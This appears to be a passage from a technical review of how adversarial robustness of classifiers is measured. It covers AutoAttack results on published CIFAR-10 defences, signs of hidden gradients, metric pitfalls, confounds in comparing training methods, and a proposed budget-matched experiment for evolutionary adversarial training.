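Croce and Hein tested 49 networks from published defences, not counting those that use randomness. For all but one, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported, and for 13 the difference was more than 10 percentage points. The table gives CIFAR-10 results, with a perturbation limit of about 8/255, for the PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues and for defences that groups led by Atzmon, Pang and Xiao published in 2019 and 2020.

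| Network | Clean | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR | FAB | Square | All four | Original paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry | 87.14% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% | 47.04% |
| Atzmon | 81.30% | 79.67% | 41.16% | 40.73% | 47.99% | 40.22% | 43.17% |
| Pang | 93.52% | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% | 31.40% |
| Xiao | 79.28% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% | 52.40% |

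The combined score is often lower than any single score because the attacks succeed on different images.

According to *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025), testing a defence with AutoAttack has become an unwritten rule. But Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a minimum test, and a stronger attack may still exist. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) explains that RobustBench therefore lists each defence's best known accuracy next to its AutoAttack score.

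Of the seven cases, standard AutoAttack suits only ER-APT. AutoAttack limits the size of pixel changes, so it can't test rotations, and it has no rules to keep a text meaningful, a program working or a network record valid. Its targeted DLR loss also needs at least four classes, and a malware detector has only two.

### Signs of hidden gradients

A network has hidden gradients when errors exist near an input but its gradients give an attacker little help in finding them. In the table, Xiao's network shows the clearest sign of this, because Square Attack did more damage than all three gradient-based attacks. Pang's network also shows a sign of it, because its accuracy was 89.48% when the attack used one loss and zero when it used the other. A study that used only the first loss would have reported an almost perfect defence.

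*Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021) describes an automatic warning that appears when Square Attack beats the three gradient-based attacks. The warning would appear for Xiao's network but not for Pang's or Atzmon's, where only the cross-entropy attack failed. It can also appear for a robust network. Square Attack beat the gradient-based attacks on Mądry and colleagues' handwritten-digit network, which still had 88.50% accuracy under all four attacks.

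Another warning sign is an attack that should be stronger but does less damage. The AutoAttack figures in the ER-APT study include such a reversal, though an error in the test is a more likely cause there than hidden gradients. A simple check is to set a very large perturbation limit. If an attacker may change each pixel by half its full range, the attacker can turn every picture plain grey, so accuracy should fall to the level of guessing, and an attack that leaves it higher isn't working.

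Hidden gradients are still a problem in recent work. *Keep It Real* (2025) tested defences that compress and reconstruct an image before classifying it. One defence resisted attacks that used its own gradients but failed against black-box attacks and attacks with substitute gradients. *Auto-ART* concludes that no single procedure for finding hidden gradients yet covers ordinary models, models with randomness, models that combine images and text, and AI agents.

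A model trained on evolved text or programs can have a similar weakness even when no gradients are involved. The sign is that it resists the generator used in training much better than it resists other attacks. In Tong and colleagues' experiments, for example, PDF detectors trained on EvadeML's output stopped almost all of its new variants but usually caught none of MalGAN's.

### Mistakes in the attack itself

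Weak attack settings can make a defence look strong even when its gradients are useful to the attacker. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) warns against using too few steps, an unsuitable step size or the wrong loss function.

Measured robustness also depends on the software used to run the attack. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) tested 102 attacks on nine image networks. They scored each attack by how close its results came to the best any attack achieved, over a range of perturbation limits. On CIFAR-10, Auto-PGD scored 90.9% in one library and 26% in another, ART. They attribute such gaps to details like the number of restarts and the choice of loss.

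ART also contains ZooAttack, the attack used in GAOR's test. The finding about Auto-PGD is a good reason to check an attack on a network with known weaknesses before trusting a high robustness score, though it doesn't show that ZooAttack is faulty.

### Robust accuracy, attack success and relative fall

Three common measures can give different impressions of the same experiment. With clean accuracy *C* and accuracy under attack *R*, they are

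$$\text{robust accuracy}=R,\qquad \text{attack success}=1-R,\qquad \text{relative fall}=\frac{C-R}{C}$$

Researchers use the same terms for different measures. Cinà and colleagues define attack success as a share of all test inputs, as in the formula above. Others count only inputs that the model classified correctly before the attack, which makes attack success equal to the relative fall in accuracy. "Robust accuracy" can also be ambiguous. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) traces the term to accuracy under PGD with a fixed step size and warns that such results depend heavily on the attack's settings.

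The relative fall can improve just because a model has become worse on unaltered inputs. In this invented example, a network classifies 1,000 images before and after retraining:

| Measure | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Correct without an attack | 900 | 600 |
| Correct under attack | 450 | 450 |
| Robust accuracy | 45% | 45% |
| Attack success, all images | 55% | 55% |
| Relative fall | 50% | 25% |

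The retrained network classifies the same number of images correctly under attack, but it gets 300 more wrong than before when there is no attack. The attacker therefore has fewer correct answers to change, and the relative drop in accuracy halves even though the network has become worse.

The relative fall also gives a misleading ranking in the ER-APT study. Jia and colleagues tuned prompts on ImageNet and tested them on satellite images. With one method, FAP, accuracy fell from 15.30% to 9.97% under attack, a relative fall of 35%. With another, AdvVLP, it fell from 18.37% to 10.67%, a relative fall of 42%. AdvVLP looks worse by the relative measure, although it was more accurate with and without the attack.

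The relative fall in accuracy is still useful for separating resistance to an attack from general accuracy, as with ER-APT's results on new classes. But it needs to be reported with clean and robust accuracy, and for a malware detector, with the false-alarm rate as well.

### Other explanations for a gain

Evolution is rarely the only difference between two training methods.

| Other difference | Example | Fairer comparison |
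|---|---|---|
| More training data | ALERT's examples could double the number of training programs | Add as many random renamings |
| More computation per example | ER-APT uses nine perturbations per image, FAP one | Give PGD nine random starts |
| More search steps | Hart and colleagues tried up to 250,000 evolved masks per list, but 500 random ones | Try equal numbers |
| Changed loss weights | ER-APT adjusts them during training | Use the same weights for both methods |
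| Few training runs | ER-APT's averages come from three random seeds | Use more seeds and report the spread |
| Small test sets | The Android study had 30 evolved test variants | Test on at least 1,000 examples |

With three runs per method, a 1.61-point gain like ER-APT's would be statistically significant only if scores usually varied by less than about 0.7 points between runs. Jia and colleagues don't report this variation for their main results.

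Test set size is a separate source of uncertainty. For a score near 50%, the 95% margin of error is about 18 points with 30 examples, 10 points with 100 and 3 points with 1,000. Testing two methods on the same examples usually makes the measured difference between them more precise than you would expect from these margins.

Even the share of altered images can affect the result, as it did for mixup in experiments by Eghbal-zadeh and colleagues. A comparison of evolved and random examples should therefore keep that share and all other augmentations the same.

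### An experiment that would isolate evolution

A decisive experiment would give every method the same number of model queries. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) counts both forward passes, which compute the model's output, and backward passes, which compute the gradient. For example, each method could use 30 passes to find a variant of an image and two more to train on it.

| Method | Use of the 30 search passes | Cases that trained a model this way |
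|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | More training on unaltered images | All except ER-APT, but without the extra training |
| Random variants | More training on random variants | Sensei, without the extra training |
| Worst-of-k | 30 random variants, keeping the hardest | Sensei, with *k* = 10 |
| PGD with restarts | Two starts of seven steps, with a final check of each | None clearly; FAP, in the ER-APT study, uses one start |
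| Mutation with selection | Six candidates for five generations | Rainbow Teaming, which has no crossover |
| Mutation, selection and crossover | Six candidates for five generations | Sensei, ER-APT, film reviews, source code, MoEvA2 |

MoEvA2's experiment on loan data also had a gradient-based arm, but the attack used in it was weak. The Android study used one algorithm without crossover, but mixed the variants it produced with those from another algorithm.

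The first two methods need no search, so on the same budget they could make 16 training updates for every one the others make. Each should keep the version that does best on a separate validation set, in case such long training causes overfitting. Because a backward pass usually takes longer than a forward pass, a second comparison should give every method equal training time instead. For malware, that time must include the sandbox checks.

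Everything else should stay the same, including the perturbation limit, the loss weights and the number of altered examples in each update. The version without crossover should produce extra mutants in place of the crossover children, so that both versions try the same number of candidates. For text, best-first search could replace PGD.

Comparing worst-of-k with random variants would then show the value of harder examples. Comparing mutation with selection against worst-of-k would show whether building on earlier candidates helps, and comparing the last two rows would show what crossover adds. No published study has trained models that differ only in whether crossover was used. Sensei comes closest to the full design, but it lacks PGD and a mutation-only version.

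The final tests should use attacks that none of the methods trained on. For images, results for AutoAttack's four parts should be reported separately, because Auto-PGD resembles the PGD arm and Square Attack resembles the evolutionary ones, which could give those arms an advantage. An adaptive attack should follow. With ten runs per method and the same variation of 0.7 points between runs, the tests could detect differences of about 0.7 points, compared with 1.6 points for three runs.

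In their survey of evolutionary computation and trustworthy AI, Dong and colleagues also find that controlled comparisons are missing. They call for more tests comparing evolutionary attacks with other black-box search methods. More generally, they write that benchmarks often assess safety and search separately, which makes it hard to tell whether similar safety gains took similar search effort. They propose a shared benchmark that measures robustness, ordinary performance and search effort under the same budget.

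Two methods can be compared by their results at a fixed budget or by the budget each needs to reach a fixed target. The Sensei study gives an example of the second comparison, since three evolved candidates per image did about as well as ten random ones.
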